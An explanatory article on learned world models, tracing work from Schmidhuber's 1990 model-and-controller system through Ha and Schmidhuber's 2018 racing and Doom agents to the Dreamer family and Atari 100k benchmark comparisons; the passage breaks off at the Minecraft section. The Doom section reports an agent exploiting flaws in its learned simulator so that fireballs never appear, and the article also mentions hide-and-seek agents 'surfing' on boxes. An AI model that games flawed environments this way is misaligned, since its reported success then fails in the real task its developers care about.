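# Progress in learned world models and simulators

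## What is a learned world model, and in what ways can one get better?

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will change when someone acts in it. For example, given a picture of a road and the command "steer left", it produces the next picture or a compressed representation of it. Engineers use these models to train robots and game-playing programs without running the real robot or game, to test driving software in situations that are rare on real roads, and to generate scenes that a person can explore.

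In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that minds reason by running small-scale models of reality. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces an early machine-learning version of this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who gave a controller a second module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The current wave of work dates from 2018, when David Ha and Schmidhuber used such a network to help an agent drive in a simple racing game.

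### The parts of the problem

The vocabulary of world models comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *Car Racing*, a small test game in the open-source library Gym, contains all the parts this vocabulary describes.

The **environment** is everything outside the player's direct control: the mechanics of the car, the track and the scoring rule. Its **state** is a complete description of one moment, including the car's position, speed and heading and the layout of the whole track. Instead of the state, the player receives an **observation**, a 96 by 96 pixel image showing the road around the car and a few instruments. An **action** is a setting of the steering, gas and brake. The **reward** is −0.1 for every frame and +1000/N for each of the track's N tiles that the car visits, so a full lap in 700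 frames earns 1000 − 70 = 930. (Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, the maintained successor, also deducts 100 points and ends the run if the car strays far off the track.) A **policy** is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose its actions from what it has observed so far.

A world model stands in for the environment. Write $s_t$ for the state at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. The model is then a mapping from a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states:

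$$p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. If the model is also to train a policy, something has to supply the reward, and Zidan and colleagues accordingly put the next observation and the reward on the left of the bar as well.

Predicting a distribution instead of a single answer helps when more than one outcome is possible. The racing game generates a new random track for every run, so you can't tell from the image whether the road beyond its edge bends left or right. A network trained to give one best guess tends to average the two bends into a blur, while a network that outputs a distribution can put half its probability on each bend and then sample one.

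A real system can't observe the true state $s_t$ directly, so it works from the history $h_t$, which is all the observations and actions so far. Many systems compress that history into a **latent state** $z_t$, a compact list of numbers that represents the situation in place of the full image. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing $z_t$ with $s_t$. The latent state is a summary the network learns in training, and its numbers need not correspond one-to-one to parts of the true state.

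To train the model, researchers collect recordings of histories, actions and what came next. They adjust $\theta$ to maximize the probability the model assigns to the recorded outcomes, without giving it the environment's rules.

### One rollout, worked by hand

A **rollout** is a chain of predictions in which each predicted step becomes the input for the next. An even smaller driving game makes the arithmetic visible. In Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* a car sits in a valley, and its whole state is a position $x$ and a velocity $v$. The action $a$ is 0 (accelerate left), 1 (coast) or 2 (accelerate right). Two lines contain all of the physics, apart from what happens at the ends of the track:

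$$v_{t+1} = v_t + 0.001\,(a_t - 1) - 0.0025\cos(3x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}$$

The car starts at rest at $x = -0.5$ and accelerates right three times. In this invented example, a network has learned the game from recordings and reproduces everything correctly except the engine's push, which is 10% too strong (0.0011 instead of 0.001). A real network's error would not be confined to one constant, but the example shows how a model error affects predictions.

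| Step | Position in the game | Position in the learned model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.49918 | −0.49908 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | −0.49754 | −0.49724 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | −0.49509 | −0.49450 | 0.0006 |

The model makes the same small mistake at each step, but every step starts from a speed that is already too high, so the gap is six times as large after three steps as after one. This is called compounding error, and it gets much worse over hundreds of steps.

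In practice, a policy would choose each action based on the latest predicted state, without running the actual game. In the racing game, each predicted state would be a colour image of 27,648 numbers, compared with two for Mountain Car.

### Hand-written engines and learned models

Anyone can read the two lines of Mountain Car, check them, and double the gravity by editing one constant. Physics engines such as MuJoCo and game engines such as Unreal also have rules that people can read, check and edit, but on a far larger scale. In its deterministic mode, an engine gives the same result every time it runs from the same start with the same inputs. It can also return a number for where an object is, how fast it is moving or whether it has just hit something.

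The price is labour. Artists and modellers build the objects, engineers calibrate masses and friction, and a new scene means doing much of it again. Some physics is also very expensive to compute. According to World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), simulating rigid bodies, fluids and cloth together costs orders of magnitude more than simulating one of them alone. (World Labs is a company that sells generated 3D environments, so it has an interest in the point, though not an obvious reason to get it wrong.)

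Building a learned model mainly requires data and computing. The model can learn from video how wet asphalt looks or how a crowd sways, without anyone writing an equation for either. The regularities it learns from its training recordings are spread over millions or billions of parameters, and no line of code in it reads "gravity = 0.0025".

A learned world model can be more useful if it gives users more than pictures. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, compared 200 works from 2018 to mid-2026 with the abilities of traditional simulators. Of the 163 that presented a system, only 6 offered a way to query the state of individual objects or the physical parameters while the model was running, and 45 explicitly reported any sensor output beyond ordinary colour images. These figures count what was reported, so a few systems may have abilities that their papers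 don't mention. Wang and colleagues also found little evidence on whether repeated runs give the same result. Repeatability hardly matters for a game, but an engineer needs it to tell whether a software change caused a crash.

The division is not absolute. World Labs' own product, Marble, generates a scene with a neural network and then exports meshes on which a conventional physics engine can run. But generated geometry can look right and still pass through itself or have the wrong scale, and the simulation will then give wrong results even if the engine works correctly.

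### Three things a model can predict

**Latent-state models** use an encoder network to compress observations into a latent state, which is a short list of numbers, and a second network to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. In many designs, a decoder also turns the latent state back into an image during training, to check that it has kept what matters. PlaNet and the Dreamer family work this way. Predicting a short list of numbers takes little compute, so an agent can practise on many rollouts. However, compression may discard a small detail that decides the outcome, such as the ball in a ball game.

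Some world models predict the next image, either as raw pixels or as image codes. Raw pixels are numerous and mostly redundant, so most large systems begin with a **tokenizer**, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a small set of codes and the other turns codes back into an image. The world model then predicts codes, so it cannot predict any detail that the tokenizer discards.

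A world model can produce the codes or pixels in two main ways. **Autoregressive generation** produces frames or codes in order, each conditioned on those before it, much as a language model writes one word after another. A **diffusion model** starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a clean image remains, which it learns to do from training images with added noise. Researchers turn it into a world model by also giving it the earlier frames and the action. Many recent systems combine the two methods, generating frames or short blocks of frames autoregressively and using diffusion to produce each one.

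**An abstract embedding.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the embedding of the future observation without reconstructing the observation itself. If the encoder outputs the same constant for every input, the network predicts perfectly but is useless. Zhu describes this problem, known as collapse, and how LeWorldModel, a 2026 system, addresses it with a training penalty that pushes the embeddings to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

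Planning is faster when the model doesn't generate pixels. Wang and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2-AC, Meta's robot-planning model, needs about 16 seconds to plan an action, while planning with generated pixels takes about 4 minutes under comparable conditions. However, a person cannot look at V-JEPA 2-AC's prediction to see what went wrong.

Researchers still disagree about whether reconstruction is worthwhile. Yann LeCun, who proposed JEPA, argues that reconstructing every pixel wastes capacity on lighting and texture that don't affect what happens next. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026) agrees that exact pixels should not be the final goal, but defends reconstruction as a way to check what a compressed representation has lost, and would use tests to settle the question. Most developers have so far chosen to generate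 images. Of the 163 systems covered by Wang and colleagues, 100 use autoregression or diffusion, 29 use latent dynamics, 5 use JEPA, and most of the rest build explicit 3D scenes. The JEPA count is somewhat lower because the selection rules excluded representation learning without actions.

### What people do with them

*Imagination training* means training a policy on a world model's rollouts instead of in the real environment. The policy acts, the model predicts the consequences and the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy. The danger is that the policy will learn to exploit any error that makes the model predict better results than the real environment would give. For example, if the model wrongly lets a car cut a corner by passing through a wall, the policy will learn to steer into the wall.

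In *planning*, the agent uses the model each time it chooses an action. It tries out many action sequences in the model, picks the best, carries out only the first action, observes the real result and plans again. Checking against reality this often keeps the rollouts short and limits the damage from errors.

*Testing a policy* means running finished policies inside the model to estimate how well they would perform outside it. The model can be useful even if every success rate it predicts is wrong, as long as it ranks the policies correctly.

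In *interactive media*, a person chooses the actions instead of a policy. The images must be convincing and arrive promptly, but physical errors do no harm if nobody notices them.

These different jobs partly explain why the term "world model" has become so loose. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts six kinds of object called world models, including future-video predictors, interactive simulators and engines for making synthetic training data. World Labs sorts the field by output into renderers (images), simulators (states) and planners (actions). *WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the stricter definitions, which requires a persistent internal state that records the effects of every action and is revised with every new observation.

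From here on, *world model* means a learned model that predicts an environment's next state or observation from its history and an action, and a *simulator* is a world model that someone uses in place of the environment. This excludes policies that only output actions and video generators that take one text prompt and then run without further input, although many world models are adapted from such generators. The definition omits the persistence requirement in Tian and colleagues' stricter one, because persistence comes in degrees and is one of the main things to measure.

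### The axes of progress

"Better" can mean at least seven things.

| Axis | What improves | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Predictions look like the real thing | Compare them with a recording kept out of training |
| Response to actions | Different actions have the right different effects | Restart from one moment with several actions |
| Consistency duration | The world stays coherent for longer while someone acts in it | Keep acting until it falls apart |
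| Speed | Frames per second, or seconds per planned action | Use a clock |
| Breadth | One model covers more kinds of environment | Try places unlike the training data |
| Physical correctness | Things fall, collide and persist as they should | Stage events with a known outcome |
| Usefulness for decisions | Policies trained, chosen or tested in the model do well outside it | Run them outside it |

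A world model can improve on one axis without improving on another. In recordings of competent driving, for example, the wheel turns left whenever the road does, so a model trained on them can predict the next frame very accurately from the road alone and ignore the steering input. Its fidelity score will be excellent, but if a beginner policy steers straight for the grass, the simulated car will still follow the bend. In the causal notation used by Yu and colleagues, the model has learned $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t)$, what tends to follow in the recordings, but training the policy requires $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, do(a_t))$, what would follow if someone set the action from outside. Conversely, a policy may learn to drive well in a model that blurs the grass and the sky but places the edge of the track correctly.

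Research on reinforcement learning has found that how accurately a model predicts one step ahead is often a poor guide to how well an agent performs with it, a result known as objective mismatch. Yu and colleagues point to two recent robotics benchmarks in which the same problem appeared in video models. In WorldArena, the models' rankings by visual quality and by usefulness did not match, and in RoboWM-Bench, good-looking video did not reliably turn into movements that completed the task.

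Even a single row of the table can combine two abilities, such as remembering how a place looked and remembering what someone did to it. Several recent systems can show a room again, looking much as it did, after the user has turned away and come back. Tian and colleagues point out that this does not establish whether a door that the user opened is still open. A test that consists only of walking in a circle through an empty building cannot distinguish the two abilities.

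Research effort has also been uneven. Of Wang and colleagues' 200 works, 125 have control over the generated world as a main contribution, 80 have interaction, 80 have stability, and about 34 have physics. These counts measure attention, not success, but it would be surprising if all seven axes improved at the same pace with such different amounts of work on each.

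## How did the first agents learn to drive and dodge inside a learned model?

*Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (Schmidhuber, 1990) connected two recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next. One, the controller, chose actions. It had "pain" and "pleasure" inputs besides its ordinary ones, and was trained to keep them at fixed desired values. The other, the model, learned to predict the controller's next inputs, including the pain. Because the model was a neural network, Schmidhuber could compute how a small change in an action would change the predicted pain, which is impossible with only the real environment. He did this by passing the error backwards through the model, which showed how to adjust the controller.

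In one variant, he trained the model on random interactions, froze it, and then trained the controller. He also warned that an imperfect model would supply wrong corrections, and that a controller stuck on one action would never generate the data needed to fix the model. The tests were small. In one, the controller had to balance a pole on a cart without any information about speeds. Before training, the pole fell after about 25 steps. Within a few hundred trials, some attempts lasted more than 1,000 steps. But the best results came when hand-written equations of the cart and pole replaced the learned model.

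Other researchers were exploring the idea that year. Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, improved plans by passing corrections through a chain of learned models. Richard Sutton's Dyna applied one learning rule to both real steps and steps generated by a model. Rawat (2026) presents Dyna alongside Schmidhuber's system in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

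### Three parts, trained in order

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) kept the division into model and controller, but because the input was game images, they needed a third part to compress them. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions, then trained the parts one after another.

**The compressor (V)** is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder takes a 64 by 64 colour image, which is 12,288 numbers, and outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve for each of 32 latent numbers (64 in the Doom experiment). The program draws the latent state $z_t$ at random from these curves, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images, plus a penalty that keeps the curves close to a standard bell curve. The penalty limits how much information $z_t$ can hold. It also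 makes the system more tolerant of slightly unrealistic latent states, which matters once another network produces them.

**The predictor (M)** is a recurrent network with a mixture density output, or MDN-RNN. It reads the current latent state and action, updates its memory $h_t$ (here the network's internal memory, not the full history), and outputs a distribution over the next latent state. For each latent number $i$ the distribution is a weighted sum of five bell curves:

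$$p(z_{t+1}^{(i)} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \pi_k^{(i)}\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_k^{(i)}, (\sigma_k^{(i)})^2\right)$$

The weights $\pi_k$ add up to 1. M can use several curves to represent an either-or event, such as whether a monster throws a fireball.

**The controller (C)** multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and adds a constant:

$$a_t = W_c\,[z_t\; h_t] + b_c$$

For racing, the controller takes 32 latent numbers and 256 memory values and outputs three actions, so it has 288 × 3 weights and 3 constants, or 867 parameters.

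| Part | Parameters, car racing | Parameters, Doom |
|---|---|---|
| Compressor (V) | 4,348,547 | 4,446,915 |
| Predictor (M) | 422,368 | 1,678,785 |
| Controller (C) | 867 | 1,088 |

Ha and Schmidhuber deliberately made C this small. V and M can learn from millions of recorded frames, each of which supplies a correct answer. C learns only from the score at the end of a game, and if it had a million weights, it would be hard to work out which ones led to a good score.

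They tuned C with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs only the final scores, so unlike the 1990 method, it doesn't require passing corrections through the model. CMA-ES keeps a bell-shaped distribution over C's possible weights, draws 64 candidates from it, and has each candidate play 16 games. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the candidates with the best average scores and draws again. Each round, called a generation, uses 1,024 games.

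### Driving: the model supplies the features

The car-racing agent learned to drive in the real game, not inside a learned model. V and M first learned from the random recordings, without any information about rewards, and C then practised in the game. At each step V compressed the real image, M updated its memory, and C chose an action from both, so M never had to generate a track. Ha's *World Models Experiments* (2018), a guide to reproducing the work, is explicit about this, but later accounts are sometimes less clear. Rawat, for example, describes the racing controller as trained on M's rollouts.

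The game counts as solved when an agent averages at least 900 over 100 consecutive random tracks. According to *Convolutional Reservoir Computing for World Models* (2019), a run lasts at most 1,000 frames. The time penalty therefore never exceeds 100 points, and any completed lap scores at least 900. A car that misses one tile in twenty and runs out of time gets 850, so the agent has to complete nearly every track. Ha could consistently score above 800 by driving very carefully, but found it hard to stay above 900.

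| Agent | Average score over 100 tracks |
|---|---|
| DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 343 ± 18 |
| A3C, another standard method (two versions) | 591 ± 45 and 652 ± 10 |
| Best entry on the Gym leaderboard | 838 ± 11 |
| V and C, without M | 632 ± 251 |
| V and a larger C, without M | 788 ± 141 |
| V, M and C | 906 ± 21 |

To Ha and Schmidhuber's knowledge, this was the first agent to solve the task. The margin was thin, since the same agent averaged 900.46 in a longer test of 1,024 tracks. Training the controller took 1,800 generations, or about 1.8 million races in the real environment, compared with 10,000 to record the data for V and M. So the experiment doesn't support the idea that a world model reduces the practice an agent needs in the real environment.

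Ha and Schmidhuber attributed the jump in score from 632 to 906 to the information M provides about what comes next. Without M, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners that it took cleanly with M. But removing M removes both prediction and memory. A compressed still image doesn't show how fast the car is moving, while any recurrent network that has processed the last few frames will carry some trace of its speed. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, asked whether M needed to be trained at all.

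Training M to predict apparently made little difference to the driving score. Corentin Tallec and colleagues rebuilt the system independently and scored 860 ± 120 with a trained M, then 870 ± 120 with M's weights left at their random starting values. They attributed their shortfall from the original 906 to having less computing power for CMA-ES, so the comparison doesn't rule out that good predictions help an agent reach the highest scores. But it does suggest that M's memory is a better explanation than its predictions for most of the gain.

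Memory, too, may matter less than Ha and Schmidhuber's results suggest. *Reinforcement Learning with Convolutional Reservoir Computing* (2019) describes agents that process images with fixed random networks. One of them had no recurrent network and scored 864 ± 79 using 512 random features of the current frame. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent without M scored only 632 using 32 learned features. Part of its trouble may have been that 32 numbers left out too much of the picture. Ha and Schmidhuber themselves noticed that V failed to reproduce the road tiles, which the score depends on.

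### Dodging: the model replaces the game

A random network can supply useful features, but it can't replace a game because its outputs are unrelated to what happens next. The second experiment therefore needed a trained predictor.

The dodging experiment used VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooter *Doom*. In the task *Take Cover*, monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs, and the player can only move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, which is about a minute. The task counts as solved if the agent averages 750 over 100 games.

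Ha and Schmidhuber again recorded 10,000 random games and trained V and M on them, but M now also predicted whether the player would die in the next frame, which allowed it to simulate a complete game. The program drew the next latent state from M's distribution, gave it to C, fed C's action back into M, and ended the game when the predicted probability of death passed 50%. The simulation used only latent states and produced no images. They then trained C with CMA-ES entirely on these rollouts, the method called imagination training in the introduction.

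The resulting controller survived an average of 918 steps in the virtual game and 1,092 ± 556 in the real one, which it had never played during training. The best leaderboard entry was 820 ± 58, and random play lasts about 210 steps. The spread of 556 is large because some games end early and others run to the limit, but the uncertainty in the average over 100 games is only about 56 steps, so the average is well above 750.

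Training inside the model saved a substantial amount of real play in *Doom*. If the 10,000 recorded games lasted about as long as random games usually do, they amount to about 17 hours of play. The controller then played up to 1.8 million practice games without the game engine. According to *World Models Experiments*, the whole experiment takes less than a day on one graphics processor and a 64-core machine, and most of the later generations add little.

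M did this with a rather poor model of the room. It kept the player from walking through walls and could move several fireballs along their paths at once, but it couldn't keep track of the number of monsters. V used some of its capacity to encode the brick pattern of the side walls. For this task, the positions of the fireballs matter much more than which monsters threw them.

### Fireballs that go out

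In early runs, the controller found a way to win without dodging that does not work in real *Doom*. Its movements kept the virtual monsters from ever firing in some games and, when a fireball did begin to form, made it disappear.

CMA-ES keeps any behavior that scores well, including moves that work only because the model is wrong. The model is usually wrong in situations that are **out of distribution**, meaning unlike its training data. C also had an advantage over any human player because its inputs included M's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

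Hand-written engines have the same weakness. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) groups the fireball case with hide-and-seek agents that learned to "surf" on boxes because of a quirk in how the simulator let them apply force.

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this problem by making the virtual game less predictable. They adjusted the **temperature** $\tau$, which controls how random each draw from M's distribution is. In the usual form of this method, each weight $\pi_k$ becomes proportional to $\pi_k^{1/\tau}$, and each curve's variance is multiplied by $\tau$. Suppose M gives "no fireball" a weight of 0.9 and "fireball" a weight of 0.1. At $\tau = 1$, a fireball appears in 10% of draws. At $\tau = 1.3$, it appears in about 16%, and at $\tau = 0.1$, in roughly one draw in 3.5 billion.

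They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in both games:

| Temperature | Score in the virtual game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller was nearly perfect in the virtual game and slightly worse than random play in the real one. The paper explains that at such a low temperature M never switches to the outcome in which a fireball forms, so the monsters don't shoot, whatever the player does, and the controller has nothing to learn from. This result is often read instead as the most extreme case of cheating.

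The comparison between 1.00 and 1.15 is better evidence for the remedy. At 1.00, where M's distribution is used as learned, the controller did worse in the real game than in the virtual one, as you would expect if it had come to rely on M's mistakes. At 1.15 it did better in the real game. A trick that depends on M responding in a particular way works less often when the response varies, while real dodging still works. But the controller trained at 1.00 had already passed the 750 mark, so the extra randomness raised a score that was already good enough. The ± figures cover only how much one trained controller varies from game to game, so they don't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

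Too much noise has a cost as well. At 1.30 the virtual game was so hard that the controller learned a cautious style, with a real score that only just counts as solved. And the virtual scores give no hint of where to stop, since they simply fall as the temperature rises. Finding the best setting took tests in the real game, even though the training didn't. (Ha's released code uses 1.25, with an expected real score above 900, so the setting doesn't have to be exact.)

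The same NIPS reviewer asked whether adding ordinary random noise to a predictor with a single output would have worked as well. Ha and Schmidhuber argue that the mixture is better suited to all-or-nothing events such as a shot. This is plausible, but their table varies only the temperature, so it doesn't compare the two approaches.

Both experiments also relied on games in which random play shows most of what the model needs to learn. A random player in *Take Cover* will still see fireballs from many angles. In a game with a locked door, random play may never get past it, and M will have no data on the other side. In *World Models*, the first version of their paper, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop for such cases: play the real game with the current controller, add the new recordings to the data, retrain the model and the controller, and repeat. They also suggested rewarding the controller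 for reaching places where M predicts badly, so that the new data would help correct the model's errors instead of leaving them for the controller to exploit. Their own agents went through the loop only once. Later latent-state agents, starting with PlaNet, made repeated data collection routine.

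## How much did later world models improve game-playing agents?

The agents of 2018 learned their world model once, from random play, one part at a time. PlaNet, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues released later that year, learned all the parts together and kept retraining them on new recordings of its own play. It chose every action by planning, without a policy network. Dreamer, its 2019 successor, kept the world model but trained a policy on rollouts. Three more versions have followed. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes one of them, DreamerV3, which is still the standard point of comparison.

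### The recurrent state-space model

PlaNet and the first three Dreamers share a design called the recurrent state-space model. It splits the latent state into two parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_t &= f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) && \text{deterministic part} \\
z_t &\sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t) && \text{stochastic part, with the image } x_t \\
\hat z_t &\sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t) && \text{stochastic part, without the image}
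\end{aligned}
$$

The deterministic part $h_t$ is the memory. The network computes it from the previous step without randomness, so information can persist for many steps. The stochastic part $z_t$ represents what $h_t$ doesn't determine, such as which way a monster has just turned. While the agent plays the real game, the encoder $q$ infers $z_t$ from the current image. During a rollout there is no image, so the predictor $p$ estimates $z_t$ instead. Three more networks use $h_t$ and $z_t$ to predict the reward, whether the game continues, and the image.

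Training minimizes three losses. The *prediction loss* is large when the model assigns a low probability to the actual image, reward or continuation. The other two measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's and predictor's distributions over $z_t$. Suppose $z_t$ records only whether a fireball has appeared, and the encoder assigns a probability of almost 1 that one has. The divergence is about 2.3 (ln 10) if the predictor assigns this a probability of 0.1, and about 0.7 if it assigns 0.5.

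The *dynamics loss* reduces this gap by moving the prediction towards the encoder's output. The *representation loss* moves the encoder's output towards the prediction, which makes latent states easier to predict. The representation loss has a tenth of the weight because an encoder can make prediction trivially easy by discarding information. For the same reason, DreamerV3 ignores any divergence below 1.

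Training all the components together lets errors in the predicted reward influence what the encoder keeps. The 2018 compressor was trained without rewards and lost the road tiles on which the score depended. However, when Hafner and colleagues blocked each learning signal in turn on 14 tasks, they found that DreamerV3 depended mostly on reconstructing the image and less on predicting reward.

### Practice in one-second rollouts

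DreamerV3's policy, called the actor, learns entirely from rollouts in the world model. Each rollout starts from a latent state taken from a recorded game and runs for 15 steps, with the actor choosing actions and the world model predicting the results. In Atari games each step covers four frames, so a rollout lasts about one second of play.

Most rewards arrive later than that, so a second network, the critic, estimates the total future reward from any latent state. The program computes a target for each step of the rollout by adding the predicted reward to a discounted value for what follows. That value is mostly the next step's target, mixed with a small share of the critic's estimate, except at the end of the rollout, where it is the critic's estimate alone. The discount is 0.997 per step, so a reward 333 steps away counts for 37% of its size. The actor becomes more likely to repeat actions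 that led to more reward than the critic expected. The actor also keeps playing the real game, and recordings of its play are added to the training data.

The 2018 *Doom* agent practised in complete virtual games of up to 2,100 steps. Dreamer's world model has a far easier task because its rollouts start from real situations and stop before much error can compound.

Each version of Dreamer worked on a wider range of tasks. The first handled only continuous control, such as moving simulated robot joints. DreamerV2 (2020) replaced the Gaussian variables in $z_t$ with categorical ones, which each take one of a fixed set of values, and passed human performance on Atari after training on 200 million frames per game. DreamerV3 mainly added ways to handle rewards of very different sizes. For example, it predicts $\text{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$ instead of a raw value $x$, which turns 10,000 into 9.2 and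 leaves small values almost unchanged. The same settings then worked on more than 150 tasks, whereas earlier agents usually needed tuning for each kind of task.

### Two hours of Atari

Two hundred million frames is more than 900 hours of play. In 2019, Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues proposed a much stricter test, **Atari 100k**, which allows an agent 100,000 steps (400,000 frames, or about two hours of play) in each of 26 games. They also introduced SimPLe, an agent that practised inside a video-prediction model.

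Scores in different games aren't comparable, so researchers convert them to a **human-normalised score**:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0 and a reference human scores 1. DreamerV3 scored 10 points in *Breakout*, where random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5, so its normalised score is 8.3 / 28.8 = 0.29. In *Boxing* it scored 82 points, compared with 0.1 for random play and 12.1 for the human, so its normalised score is 81.9 / 12 = 6.8.

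One game like *Boxing* can raise the mean more than many games like *Breakout* combined. DreamerV3 beats the human in only seven of the 26 games, and its median score is 0.49. Its mean is 1.25, above the human level of 1, because *Boxing*, *Krull* and *Up N Down* supply more than half of the total. The other 23 games average 0.66.

| Agent | Year | What the world model predicts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
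| SimPLe | 2019 | Next frame | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| IRIS | 2022 | Image codes, in order | 1.05 | 0.29 |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | Latent state | 1.25 | 0.49 |
| DIAMOND | 2024 | Next frame, by diffusion | 1.46 | 0.37 |
| Simulus | 2025 | Image codes | 1.61 | 0.74 |
| EASimulus | 2026 | Image codes and changes in the image | 1.82 | 0.77 |

The first three rows come from Hafner and colleagues, and the others come from *From Observations to Events* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026). IRIS uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a tokenizer's codes. DIAMOND applies diffusion directly to pixels, on the theory that small visual details matter in Atari.

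The *Breakout* results support that theory. The ball is only a few pixels across, and DIAMOND scored 132, against 84 for IRIS and 10 for DreamerV3. In *Frostbite*, however, DIAMOND scored 274 and DreamerV3 scored 3,377. DIAMOND has a higher mean score than DreamerV3 but a lower median, so which looks better depends on which average is used.

Diffusion on pixels is also slow. According to Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, training DIAMOND on one game takes 98 hours on an A100 graphics processor. Their own agent, JEDI, applies diffusion to a latent state 12 times smaller than the image and needs 38 hours. Its mean is similar to DIAMOND's, with the strengths in different games. (They report the better of two settings for each game, which flatters JEDI somewhat.)

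Small differences in the table mean little, because the same agent can score quite differently when different researchers run it. The version of DreamerV3 that Peng and colleagues used had a mean of 1.15 and a median of 0.58. It scored 17 in *Pong*, where the original scored −4, but less than half the original's score in *Up N Down*. The comparison between Simulus and EASimulus is better evidence, since Peng and colleagues ran both agents five times. EASimulus adds one task to Simulus, predicting where the image will change noticeably, and its mean is 13% higher.

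EASimulus has the best result in these sources for an agent that practises in a world model and doesn't search ahead during play. It beats the human reference score in only 12 of the 26 games. In *Seaquest* it scores 1,406 against the reference score of 42,055, and in *Private Eye* it scores 100 against 69,571. Most of the recent rise in the mean score has come from games where agents already beat the human reference.

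### How much of this is due to the world model?

A *model-free* agent learns only from real experience. If the best model-free agents do as well as world-model agents with the same two hours of play, then practice in a world model can't be the reason for the fast learning.

*NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps to separate the possible causes. The agent never generates a rollout, but in training it has the side tasks of predicting the next image and the total reward over the next few steps. Liu and colleagues tested it with and without these tasks.

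| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ without either task | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| With next-image prediction | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| With both tasks | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.25 | 0.49 |

The two prediction tasks close more than half the gap in mean score between plain model-free learning and DreamerV3. The next-image predictor is itself a small world model, but NASDAQ uses it only to learn better features from the images. The rest of the gap can't all be attributed to practice in rollouts, because DreamerV3's network is also 40 times larger. Prediction closes less of the gap in median score. Next-image prediction alone didn't raise the median at all, so its gain in the mean came from a minority of games.

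Bigger model-free agents do better still. BBF, which Max Schwarzer and colleagues published in 2023, has a mean score of about 2.2, well above EASimulus. It too learns to predict its own future features and never trains in rollouts. Researchers continue to build on it, most recently in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026). World-model papers often leave BBF out of their tables. For instance, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) mentions it but compares its agent only with other model-based agents that don't search ahead.

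The same paper names EfficientZero V2 as the record holder in mid-2025, and its mean is about 2.4. EfficientZero V2 has a learned model, which it uses to search through possible moves before every action. So an agent with a world model has the highest score, but only by a small margin, and its advantage may come from the search. The scores also aren't perfectly comparable. The first EfficientZero, for example, used higher-resolution images than the standard setting and ended some games early to get more varied data.

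Model-free agents can also roughly match world-model agents when there is far more data. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested an agent called Wayfarer on ten Atari games known for hard exploration, with 200 million frames each. Wayfarer learns its own multi-step skills, such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder, and chooses among them. Overall, it roughly matched DreamerV3. DreamerV3 had the higher mean, helped by an exceptional score in *Beam Rider*, while Wayfarer did better in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. Neither got a positive score in *Pitfall!*.

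On Atari, the evidence that prediction helps agents learn good features is much stronger than the evidence that practice in rollouts helps them. Practice in rollouts matters more when an agent can't try things in the real environment at all.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Finding a diamond in *Minecraft* takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. The player must cut wood, craft a series of tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron, and find diamond ore deep underground. Every game takes place in a new, randomly generated world. An agent that acts at random almost never gets far enough to learn what the later steps are for.

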